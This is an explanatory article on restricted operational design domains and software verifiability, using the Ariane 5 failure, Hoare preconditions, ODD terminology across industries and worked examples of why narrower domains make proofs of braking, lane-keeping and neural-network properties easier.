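# Restricted operational design domains and the verifiability of software components

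## What is an operational design domain, and what does it mean to verify a component?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system, or one of its components, is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road type, weather and speed. The idea applies to any software component, meaning a part of a program with its own inputs, outputs and job, though other fields have other names for it. Engineers can build a component for a few stated conditions or for whatever conditions its users run it under. The narrower component is usually easier to prove correct but can be used in fewer places.

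A component can also have a domain that nobody has recorded in a place where its next users will look. The guidance software of the European rocket Ariane 5 had this problem, and the case is documented well enough to introduce most of the subject's vocabulary.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the results to the main computer. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as the one already flying on Ariane 4.

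The computer in the standby unit stopped 36.7 seconds after H0, the command to ignite the main engine, and roughly 30 seconds after lift-off. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and put a diagnostic bit pattern on the data line. The main computer read this pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic loads tore the rocket apart at H0 + 39 seconds.

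Both units had failed at the same instruction, which converted a number from 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer. A 16-bit signed integer can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and the number was too big. It was the "horizontal bias", an internal variable related to the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The software computed it to judge how precisely the unit had aligned itself on the launch pad, so the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane models. On those models, it allowed the launch team to restart a countdown that had halted in its last seconds without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it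 for commonality with the earlier models.

The engineers knew that conversions of this kind could fail. They had analysed every operation that might raise an exception, the signal a program gives when it cannot carry out an operation, and had found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three, including horizontal bias, unprotected. The Board heard that this was because protection takes processor time and the unit's computer had a workload ceiling of 80%. The engineers judged it safe because physical limits, or a large safety margin, would keep the values small. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

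### Specification, testing and proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do. The inertial unit's specification required the processor to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down. The supplier followed this requirement, and the shutdown led to the loss of the rocket. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. The unit therefore did much of what its specification required, but the specification was wrong for that rocket, so the Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the unit's software.

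Engineers have two broad ways to check a component against a specification. They can test it by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results, or they can attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that the component, or a model of it, meets its specification for every case in a stated domain. Testing can refute a claim of correctness with one failing case inside the domain (a counterexample), but it can establish the claim only by covering the whole domain, which is rarely possible. A single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible bit patterns, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

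The Board found that an ordinary ground test would have exposed the fault behind the flight 501 failure, so testing did not miss it because there were too many cases to check. The test would have fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals matching the predicted flight while a turntable imitated the rocket's turning. Nobody ran this test. The project did run many simulations of the complete flight, but with software stand-ins for the two inertial units. The engineers chose this arrangement in 1992, partly because they expected the units to be fully qualified by the time the simulations ran. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on the ground with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

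The tests missed the fault because nobody had based them on Ariane 5's flight conditions. A proof can likewise cover the wrong conditions. A 1990 proof that horizontal bias never overflows on any Ariane 4 trajectory would have been sound, but it would not have applied to Ariane 5.

### Preconditions

The standard way of writing down what a proof depends on goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts Hoare's paper of 1969 among three that started the field, after one by Alan Turing in 1949 and one by Robert Floyd in 1967. As Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, observed, the results of a program often depend on the values its variables have before it starts. He proposed to state those "preconditions of successful use" in the same logical language as the results. In today's notation the statement is

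{P} C {Q}

and it means: if P holds before the component C runs, then Q holds after it has run. P is the precondition. Q is the specification of the result. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead, and used the letter Q for it.)

His own example is a program that divides a whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 7 and y = 2, the remainder goes 7, 5, 3, 1 and the program stops with q = 3, which is correct because 7 = 1 + 2 × 3. This run tests only one pair of numbers. The proof uses the equation x = r + y × q, which holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass through the loop keeps it true, because subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q leaves r + y × q unchanged. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y. So for any non-negative whole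 numbers x and y, if the program ends, its quotient and remainder are correct.

If y is 0, the division program keeps subtracting 0 and never ends. Hoare stated that his notation guarantees Q only "provided that the program successfully terminates". He wrote that a program may fail to terminate because it loops forever or because it exceeds a limit of the machine, such as the range of numbers it can hold. The precondition must also require y > 0 to guarantee that the division program delivers an answer. This gives a stronger guarantee over a slightly smaller domain.

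The second kind of failure is the one on Ariane flight 501. Here C is the conversion, Q is "the integer equals the horizontal bias, rounded", and P contains no condition. On Hoare's reading the statement is still true when the number is too large, because it covers only conversions that complete. Hoare thought it probably best to prove this conditional correctness and rely on the machine to give a warning when it had to abandon a program. On flight 501 the machine did give a warning, but the main computer used it to steer the rocket. For software that steers something, the guarantee has to include finishing without an exception, so P must require the horizontal bias to lie between −32,768 and 32,767, in whatever units the software stores it.

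One of Hoare's rules shows when a guarantee carries over to a component's new setting. If {P} C {Q} holds, it still holds when P is replaced by any condition that implies P. The conditions of early flight on Ariane 4 implied that horizontal bias stayed in range, so the guarantee applied to every Ariane 4 launch with no further work on the code. The conditions on Ariane 5 did not imply this, so the guarantee did not carry over. Hoare had discussed a similar problem, moving a program from one design of computer to another. He wrote that if a proof relies on a peculiarity of the first machine, that reliance must be "explicitly quoted as one of the preconditions of successful use", so that whoever moves the program can see where it needs to change.

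### The dispute over the contract

Seven months after the explosion, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued in *Design by Contract* that a written precondition would probably have saved the rocket. Bertrand Meyer designed Eiffel, a programming language in which each routine can carry a contract, which states what the routine assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. He and Jean-Marc Jézéquel rejected the usual explanations of a software failure, including bad management and poor testing, and blamed what they called a reuse specification error. Reuse without a contract, they wrote, is "sheer folly". They said the limit on horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. In Eiffel, a line at the head of the routine would have required horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum. Eiffel could then have checked this condition automatically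 during tests. More important in their view, reviewers would have checked every use of the routine against the condition and seen at once that Ariane 5 did not meet it.

On one point they gave the original engineers more credit than the evidence supports. They held that the analysis behind the unprotected variable was right for Ariane 4, and that an engineer who has proved that a condition cannot arise need not check for it. The conclusion was right for Ariane 4, but the engineers had made a correct guess with a margin, not a proof. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it found that the designers had not fully understood what values horizontal bias might take after lift-off.

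The fullest reply is Ken Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), which lists what must go right before a written precondition helps. Someone has to think of writing it, and the Ariane engineers believed the overflow would not happen. They have to write it correctly, and the right people then have to read it with the right information. Garlington finds two errors in the sample precondition in Jézéquel and Meyer's own article. It treats horizontal bias as an integer, but the failure occurred while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have crashed before reaching the check. It also sets an upper limit but no lower one, so it would accept large negative numbers that would overflow too.

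Garlington's point about information matters more. One company supplied the inertial unit, which had the limit on horizontal bias, while another was responsible for the whole rocket and therefore for its trajectory. The partners had deliberately left the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a reviewer at the supplier could have read a flawless precondition and had nothing to compare it with. A reviewer at the prime contractor had the trajectory but worked for a firm that had agreed to omit it. Garlington thought that testing the integrated system was a more reliable remedy, and the Board's findings support him on this.

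Jézéquel and Meyer both later said that critics had read too much into their original article. Jézéquel called it "much less ambitious" than Garlington made out, and Meyer (2000), in the Usenet post *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, denied having claimed that Eiffel by itself would have prevented the bug. Apart from the choice of language, the two sides largely agree that a component's limits should be explicit and that somebody who knows the new conditions must compare them with those limits. The Board had asked for a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. The comparison requires both. No evidence from the case can settle whether reviewers under deadline would have made the comparison.

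### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. Most other definitions repeat the one given by SAE International, the engineering body whose document J3016 defines the levels of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the 2018 wording, which defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

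The term is a little older. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2016) already defines it, and notes that it replaces many uses of "driving mode" in the previous edition. A driving mode is a type of driving, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling in a traffic jam. The newer term also covers where and when the driving happens. *ODD description elements* (2022), by DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces SAE's 2018 wording to a definition that the US Department of Transportation proposed in 2016, which mentions road types, speed range and weather. Since both bodies were defining the term in the same year, it is hard to credit either one alone.

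An ODD plays the same role for a vehicle as the precondition P does for a program. One of SAE's examples is a driving system that works only inside a particular military base, below 25 miles per hour and in daylight. If P stands for those conditions, C for the driving system, and Q for "the vehicle completes its trip without a collision", then together they have the same form as Hoare's statement.

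An ODD differs from a Hoare precondition in ways that cause problems later. Hoare's precondition concerns the values of a program's variables, which the program can inspect, whereas an ODD concerns conditions in the world. Software has to infer daylight, for example, from camera readings, and sometimes gets it wrong. On Ariane, rocket engineers could describe the trajectory, but the code handled horizontal bias, and nobody had worked out the bias from the trajectory. Hoare's precondition also has to hold only once, at the start, while a vehicle's conditions have to hold until the trip is over. Designers therefore add a domain monitor, which checks during operation whether current conditions are still inside the domain. Finally, SAE's definition, in J3016, covers only what a system is designed to do. J3016 describes and classifies but imposes no requirements, so a manufacturer can state an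 ODD in full without proving anything about the vehicle operating within it.

### Restricted and general-purpose components

A component is restricted if its makers claim correctness only inside a stated, limited domain. It is general-purpose if they intend it for many uses or conditions that are not fixed when they build it. Most real components lie somewhere between these two extremes.

J3016 illustrates this scale for driving. A level 4 system drives without a human standing by, but only within a prescribed ODD. SAE's examples include a shuttle on a corporate campus and a delivery vehicle in a business district. A level 5 system does the same with an ODD that SAE calls "unlimited", meaning all on-road situations that a human driver could manage. That still excludes open fields and roads under a metre of water. The far end of the scale, which few physical systems reach, is a component whose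 precondition in Hoare's notation is "true", so it must meet its guarantee under any conditions.

In this notation, one domain is narrower than another if every situation in the first also belongs to the second. Many pairs of domains cannot be ranked this way. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, describes a low-speed shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system that needs a four-lane divided road and dry weather. Neither domain contains the other, so it makes little sense to ask which component is more restricted.

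Where domains do match, narrowing one is a recognised way to make a safety argument succeed. According to University of York guidance on autonomous systems, developers who cannot demonstrate enough assurance within the conditions they have defined may need to restrict those conditions further. This advice becomes absurd at its limit, because a component whose precondition no situation satisfies is correct by definition but can never be used.

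If the limit on horizontal bias had been clearly stated, the engineers of Ariane 5 could have used some processor time to protect the variable, or switched the alignment function off at lift-off, as the Board later recommended. They would have lost nothing they needed. Other components are most useful in the conditions that are hardest to prove anything about, so a restriction that makes the proof possible also excludes their most valuable work. Engineers therefore need to know how much usefulness a restriction removes and how much certainty they gain from it.

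## What is this property called?

Engineers in several fields restrict components to verify them, but no single accepted term means "verifiable because limited to a safe domain". The property involves a component, a set of conditions, and a claim that the component meets its specification wherever those conditions hold. Most existing terms name the conditions, and a few name the component or the claim. None conveys that the component is limited because a proof would otherwise fail or be too hard.

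One example can illustrate all the terms. Suppose a carmaker builds a lane-keeping function, which steers a car to keep it between the lane markings, and designs it only for dry motorways.

### Four domains in driving

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE's definition of an ODD leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" unexplained and does not relate the ODD to any larger set. Shakeri's remedy starts from a list of attributes of the surroundings, each with a data type, meaning the set of values it can take. Road type, for instance, can be motorway, regional or rural. The operational domain (OD) is then every combination of values:

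OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

where D₁ is the set of values of the first attribute, and so on. For the lane-keeping function, take two attributes: road type, with its three values, and road surface, either dry or wet. The OD has 3 × 2 = 6 members. An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, here "road type = motorway" and "surface = dry", and the ODD is the subset of the OD that satisfies them all. In this case it has one member, (motorway, dry).

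The current operational domain (COD) is the combination of conditions at the car's present time and place. The car is inside its ODD exactly when the COD satisfies the specification, and a domain monitor checks this. When rain wets the road, the COD becomes (motorway, wet) and the car leaves its ODD.

Shakeri separates the ODD from its specification because an ODD can be infinite while its specification stays short. Adding speed as an attribute creates infinitely many combinations but adds only one statement to the specification. A short specification also leaves attributes out, and somebody has to decide how to treat them. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an omitted attribute may take any value, so a specification of "motorway, dry" allows fog.

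Even this small formal system has inconsistencies. Shakeri's example limits a vehicle to motorways without pedestrians and to speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula says less than 60, so it excludes a car doing exactly 60 that the description allows. Speed is also a property of the vehicle, although Shakeri defines the OD by the vehicle's surroundings. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying ODDs, has an annex on "operational design conditions", a wider term that adds aspects internal to the vehicle.

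Shakeri does not define the fourth domain, the target operational domain (TOD). ISO defines it as the set of conditions in which people will expect a driving system to operate. BSI (2023) defines it more plainly as the real-world conditions a system may experience during deployment. If the carmaker sells its function in Glasgow, the TOD includes wet motorways.

It is not obvious whether the TOD or the ODD should be larger. In a single clause, ISO writes that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, that the ODD can generally be expected to be a superset of the TOD, and that either is possible. The clause seems to use "TOD" in two senses. The first is a description of a place, which nearly always contains something the designers did not cover. The second is a requirement that a city sets for every vehicle on its streets, so the TOD must fit inside the ODD of any vehicle that complies.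 Glasgow's rain makes the TOD the larger set in the first sense and disqualifies the lane-keeping function in the second. Under either reading, the system needs measures to reduce the risk wherever the TOD extends beyond the ODD, as ISO instructs.

### Envelopes and allocated domains in aviation

Aircraft engineers used the term "flight envelope" for a restricted domain long before carmakers had a term for one. A flight envelope is the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should function. It leaves out other conditions, such as air temperature.

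The closest term for this property comes from US airworthiness rules for smaller aeroplanes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Structural design envelope* (2024) requires an applicant to determine the range of design and operational parameters "for which the applicant will show compliance", which ties the domain to the demonstration of compliance. However, the rule covers airframe strength, not software.

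*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts the driving vocabulary to aircraft parts that learn their behaviour from data. Its OD specifies all foreseeable conditions under which the finished product should fulfil its missions. Engineers allocate the OD to the layers of the design, from system to subsystem to individual item, as they do with requirements. Each layer's share is its ODD, so one aircraft has many ODDs.

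The worked example is a component for take-off. Its operational design domain (ODD) runs from a standstill to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The learned model inside the component has a smaller ODD that starts at sea level, because there is too little data on take-offs from below it. Some combinations within these ranges never occur, such as an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. An ODD is therefore often smaller than the full set of combinations that its separate ranges allow.

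In this scheme an ODD can also be larger than the product's OD, which Shakeri's definition rules out. Kaakai and colleagues allow this to make a part robust. For example, the carmaker might require the network that finds lane markings in camera images to work on damp roads, even though it sells the whole function only for dry ones.

This makes "operational domain" the least stable term of all. Shakeri uses it for every combination of attribute values, and Kaakai and colleagues use it for a product's foreseeable conditions. ISO uses it for any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones for testing. ASAM uses it for "what the world actually is", in contrast to what the designers intended. ASAM also insists that a driving feature has only one ODD, so if a feature works by day and by night, its ODD includes both.

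According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency bases its draft approach to certifying AI on an operational domain (OD) and an operational design domain (ODD) but gives developers no further guidance on either concept.

### Partial functions and contracts in programming theory

Mathematicians call a function partial if it gives a result for only some of the inputs in the set on which it is nominally defined. Division is partial because dividing by 0 has no result, and the number conversion that failed on Ariane 5 is partial too. The term describes the component, and the limit comes from the operation itself. If someone instead chooses a smaller set of inputs than the function would accept, mathematicians call the result the restriction of the function to that set.

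Neither term covers what happens outside the domain. A mathematical function has no result there. A lane-keeping function may likewise have no correct output for a wet road, but the car's wheels will still be at some angle.

The claim can be called an assume-guarantee contract, like those in Eiffel. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues limit the assumptions to things that do not belong to the component. For lane keeping, a contract might assume a dry motorway and visible markings, and guarantee that the car stays within its lane. Like an ODD, an assumption can apply the whole time the component runs.

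The same paper distinguishes strong contracts from weak ones. The assumptions of a strong contract must hold in every system where the component is meant to be used, while those of a weak contract need to hold only in some. The carmaker could use a strong contract to require a working camera in every car, and a weak one to promise a tighter tolerance only for cars with a sharper camera. Together, the strong assumptions define the component's domain, which is where it may be used. A contract does not by itself show that any real road or car meets these assumptions.

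### Reusable parts in safety standards

Suppliers often build a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, defines it as a safety-related element "not developed in a particular context, but with assumptions of use". As Šljivo and colleagues explain, the supplier assumes a context, including the safety requirements and the design of the surrounding system, and develops the part for that context. Whoever installs the part must then establish that the assumptions are valid. The name is therefore misleading, since it suggests a part that works anywhere. Šljivo and colleagues developed one such part, a software component that moves a lifting arm to a set position, and reused it in two construction machines.

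The complete lane-keeping function would not qualify as a safety element out of context. ISO 26262 uses the word "item" for a combination of sensor, controller and actuator that performs a function of the whole vehicle, and an element out of context can be part of an item but cannot be one. The carmaker could buy the lane-detection software on these terms. (ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which sets the standard's vocabulary, is under revision, so the wording may change.)

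The conditions attached to such a part go by several names. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* uses "assumptions of use" for the conditions under which customers use its chips. Suppliers collect these kinds of conditions in a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, defines software as "safe" if it fulfils specific safety requirements under stated conditions, so calling a component safe without its manual is an incomplete claim.

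For aircraft, the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) defines a reusable software component as the software and its supporting records and documentation. The records show how far the software meets DO-178B, the aviation industry's software standard. The developer must state the component's limitations, its intended use and the assumptions behind each part of the evidence. If the firm that installs the component does not satisfy an assumption (for instance, that the compiler stays the same), the firm gets no credit for the objective that depends on it. Acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next, and a modified component loses its acceptance. The FAA still lists this guidance as active.

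These terms are the most useful for reuse because they specify who must provide what evidence to whom. But many of their conditions concern processors, compilers and interfaces, and a supplier can document all of those without mentioning operating conditions such as rain.

### Intended purpose and applicability domain

In European product law, the nearest term is "intended purpose". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines it as the use for which a provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Medical device law has a similar term. The term covers what the provider has promised, whether or not the product can do it. If such a definition applied to the lane-keeping function, an advertisement that showed the car steering itself through a rainstorm could extend the intended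 purpose to wet roads, even if the engineers had specified only dry ones.

Chemists who predict the properties of molecules face the opposite problem, because they have a working model and need to find out where to trust it. They fit a statistical model to measured compounds and then use it to estimate a property of a new compound, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The model's applicability domain is the range of structures and responses for which it predicts with a given reliability. The OECD's 2004 principles for validating such models call for a defined domain of applicability. Modellers usually determine this domain from the data, for example by checking whether a new molecule lies within the range of the measured ones or close enough to its nearest neighbours.

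The same method would restrict the lane-keeping network to roads that resemble its training images. That resemblance supports a claim about the network's average error, but the network can still fail on one of these roads.

### The terms compared

| Term | Field and source | What it names | For lane keeping on dry motorways | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Driving (Shakeri) | Conditions | All six combinations of road type and surface | What the function can handle |
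| Operational design domain | Driving (Shakeri) | Conditions | Motorway and dry | Whether the function works there |
| Target operational domain | Driving (ISO) | Conditions | Glasgow's motorways, wet and dry | What the designers covered |
| Current operational domain | Driving (ISO) | Conditions | This stretch of road now | What comes next |
| Flight envelope | Aviation (Kaakai and colleagues) | Conditions | Nearest match: permitted pairs of speed and bend radius | Anything not on the axes |
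| Allocated ODD | Aviation (Kaakai and colleagues) | Conditions for one part | Brightness and blur that the lane-detection network must handle | Whether the parts work together |
| Partial function | Mathematics | Component | A steering rule with no result for wet roads | What the car does there |
| Contract | Programming theory (Šljivo and colleagues) | Claim | If dry motorway, then the car stays in its lane | Whether the road is dry |
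| Safety element out of context | Car safety (ELISA) | Component | Lane-detection software for an assumed car | Whether the real car matches |
| Reusable software component | Aviation safety (FAA) | Component and its evidence | Nearest match: the same software with its test records | Conditions nobody wrote down |
| Assumptions of use | Safety standards (Microchip) | Conditions | Camera model, mounting and processor | Often, the road and weather |
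| Intended purpose | EU law | Claim | What the manual and the advertisements promise | Whether the promise is true |
| Applicability domain | Chemistry | Conditions | Roads similar to the training images | A guarantee for any one road |

### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

Software engineers also use "domain" for a program's subject area. The domain of a patient records program is hospitals, and "domain-specific" means made for a particular subject. "Domain-restricted" refers to conditions of use. A hospital records program that must accept any patient at any hour is domain-specific but has hardly any restriction. A square-root routine proved correct only for numbers between 0 and 1 is domain-restricted, but programs on any subject can use it. The lane-keeping function is specific to driving and restricted to dry motorways, and only the restriction belongs in its precondition.

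A second confusion is between the domain a designer declares (D) and the domain where the component actually works (W). Verifying the component means showing that D lies entirely within W, which doesn't require knowing how far W extends. If the lane-keeping function is declared for dry motorways and also works on wet ones, the declaration is merely cautious, but if it loses the markings in low sun on a dry motorway, that case is a counterexample to the claim that D lies within W.

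Kaakai and colleagues describe how D can be wrong without anyone noticing. In their take-off example, the designers list speed and altitude but omit air temperature. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, well inside the declared ranges, the model can then produce a response that would suit Mach 0.225. A domain monitor may not catch this, because the designers would have included the missing condition in the domain if the monitor could measure it. The same example shows that the domain of actual use is a third, separate domain. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the domain "as operated" might reach Mach 0.5. This reveals a missing requirement or a misuse, but it doesn't show whether the component works at that speed.

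Correctness inside a domain is also different from robustness at its edge. A function that steers well on dry motorways but swerves when it rains is correct on its domain, because its guarantee covers only dry motorways. One that hands control to the driver when it rains but drifts out of its lane on dry bends is robust at the edge but incorrect inside. The FAA asks for both correctness and robustness in reusable components, reasoning that software for many applications must anticipate out-of-range data and unexpected input. The boundary itself is still part of the domain, and Kaakai and colleagues require correct behaviour at "edge cases", where exactly one parameter is at its permitted extreme, and at the feasible corners, where several are. Machine-learning researchers often use "robust" differently, to describe a model whose output stays nearly the same when its input changes slightly,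 which can apply to points deep inside the domain.

### Which term to use

"Operational design domain" is the obvious term for the limits of a finished driving product, and it also works well for other software that operates in the physical world. A buyer or a city can use "target operational domain" to describe where the product will go, but should note whether the term describes the place or sets a requirement. A proof needs a precondition or a contract, because these state the limit and the guarantee together. When one firm passes a part to another, "safety element out of context" or "reusable software component" is better, since each comes with rules for handing over the assumptions and the evidence. "Applicability domain" suits a model whose limits somebody has estimated from data, and "intended purpose" fits discussions of what a provider has promised.

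"Restricted component" is an adequate general name for the software itself, as long as writers state the domain after it. The name does not imply that anyone has proved anything, so a carmaker with a proof should state the full result, such as "proved to stay in its lane on dry motorways with visible markings".

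## Why is a component easier to prove correct on a smaller domain?

Narrowing a domain can help a proof in two ways. It can make a false claim true by removing the situations in which the component fails, or make a true claim easier to prove by leaving fewer or simpler situations to check. Engineers need to know which benefit they are getting. A carmaker loses nothing it could safely have offered when it excludes roads where its lane-keeping function fails. But if it excludes roads where the function works, only because the proof would take too long, it loses useful conditions that a better proof method might recover.

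### Making a false claim true

Suppose an automatic braking system detects an obstacle 50 m ahead. It takes 0.5 s to react, during which the car keeps its speed v, and then it brakes at a steady 6 m/s². The car covers 0.5v metres before braking and v²/(2 × 6) = v²/12 metres while braking, so it needs exactly 50 m to stop when

0.5v + v²/12 = 50

Multiplying by 12 gives v² + 6v − 600 = 0, and the positive solution is v = −3 + √609, or about 21.7 m/s (78 km/h). This is the highest speed from which the car can stop without hitting the obstacle.

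On a wet road, the tyres might allow a deceleration of only 3 m/s². The braking distance becomes v²/6, and the highest safe speed falls to about 15.9 m/s (57 km/h). A car travelling at 78 km/h on this road would need 89 m to stop, and would still be doing about 55 km/h when it reached the obstacle. Fog also lowers the limit, to about 52 km/h on a dry road if the system can detect obstacles only 25 m ahead.

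The claim "it always stops in time" is therefore false, so no method can prove it. The claim becomes true if the domain limits speed to 78 km/h and requires both enough grip to brake at 6 m/s² and a sight distance of at least 50 m. The proof is then the algebra above. All three conditions are necessary, because dropping any one allows a counterexample.

These three limits are simple, but they exclude more than they need to. A car doing 50 km/h on the wet road would also stop in time. A domain that allowed every combination of speed v, braking rate a and sight distance s with 0.5v + v²/2a ≤ s would include this case and exclude only the situations in which the claim fails.

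Lane keeping needs a similar restriction. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, point out that no lane-keeping function can hold a car in its lane on a bend at every possible speed. They therefore added a speed limit to the domain:

v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and κ is the curvature of the car's path, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. With their value of μ = 0.8, a bend of radius 167 m allows about 130 km/h. The tightest bend in their study has a radius of under 7 m and allows about 26 km/h.

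### Fewer cases to check

The most direct way to prove a claim is to check every case. Model checkers, which exhaustively explore a finite model of a system, originally listed the model's states one by one. A combinatorial explosion in the number of states severely limited the size of the models they could handle (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*).

The number of cases grows quickly because it multiplies with each added variable. One 16-bit variable has 65,536 possible values. Three have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 78 hours to test them all. Four have as many combinations as a single 64-bit input, which would take the same computer 585 years.

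The same multiplication applies when a domain is restricted. If the domain limits each of the four variables to a tenth of its values, the number of combinations falls by a factor of 10,000, and the check takes about 21 days. If it instead fixes one variable at a single value and leaves the other three alone, the check takes 78 hours. Designers can therefore shorten the check more by fixing one variable, for example by allowing only one road surface, than by narrowing the ranges of several.

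Later model checkers represent large groups of states compactly instead of listing each state. Tools that handle real-valued quantities, such as speeds and distances, have to work with whole sets of values because they cannot list every value.

### Tighter over-approximations

A tool that reasons about sets usually computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour of the component and perhaps some impossible ones. The simplest kind gives each variable an interval between a lowest and a highest value. If every behaviour in the computed set meets the specification, so does every real one. If some behaviour in the set violates the specification, the analysis does not establish whether the component could really behave that way, so the tool may raise a false alarm about a correct program. Urban and Miné describe this as the trade-off for full automation on large programs.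 Astrée, a tool of this kind that aircraft makers use, still handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

A very small neural network shows how a smaller domain removes false alarms. A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. One of the most widely used activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

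ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A positive sum passes through unchanged, in which case the unit is active. A negative sum becomes 0, and the unit is inactive. Now take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and the claim that f(x) is at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. The claim is true, since f(x) is just the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1 there.

Interval bounds cannot prove that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5 when x is in [−1, 1]. Each term ranges over [0, 1], so adding the intervals gives [0, 2]. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the interval calculation does not account for both terms depending on the same x. On the smaller domain [0, 1], the first term equals x and the second is 0, so the sum lies in [0, 1], which proves the claim on that domain.

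Restricting the domain can make a claim true without making it provable by a given method. For the same network, the claim that f(x) is at most 0.5 is false on [−1, 1] but true on [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval bounds prove the claim on [0, 0.5] but not on [−0.5, 0.5], where they give an output range of [0, 1].

The general rule for one unit is simple. Suppose each input xⱼ may differ from a central value by at most εⱼ, and the unit multiplies it by a weight aⱼ. Then the unit's sum may differ from its own central value by at most

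|a₁|ε₁ + |a₂|ε₂ + … + |aₙ|εₙ

For example, suppose a unit's input is the sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. If x₁ and x₂ both range over [−1, 1], the central value is 1 and the possible deviation is 2 + 3 = 5, so the sum lies in [−4, 6] and the unit may be active or inactive. If x₁ stays within 0.1 of 1 and x₂ within 0.1 of 0, the central value is 3 and the deviation is 0.5, so the sum lies in [2.5, 3.5] and the unit is always active. Current verifiers usually bound each unit by linear functions of the network's inputs, which preserves some of the relationships between units that plain intervals lose. These bounds also tighten as the input ranges shrink.

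### Fewer branches

A program branches wherever a condition determines which of two pieces of code runs. If a braking program has separate code for wet roads and its precondition requires a dry road, the wet-road code never runs inside the domain, so the proof can skip it.

Each ReLU in a neural network is either active or inactive. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, and standard methods can quickly check a linear claim about it. If n ReLUs could be in either state, there may be as many as 2ⁿ combinations to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

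Katz and colleagues' comparison of solvers shows how much branching slows verification. They gave Gurobi, a widely used linear programming solver, eight simple questions about these networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. They found from its logs that it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not. Reluplex, the solver they built, puts off splitting for as long as possible, and it answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Often, after it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds fixed all the others.

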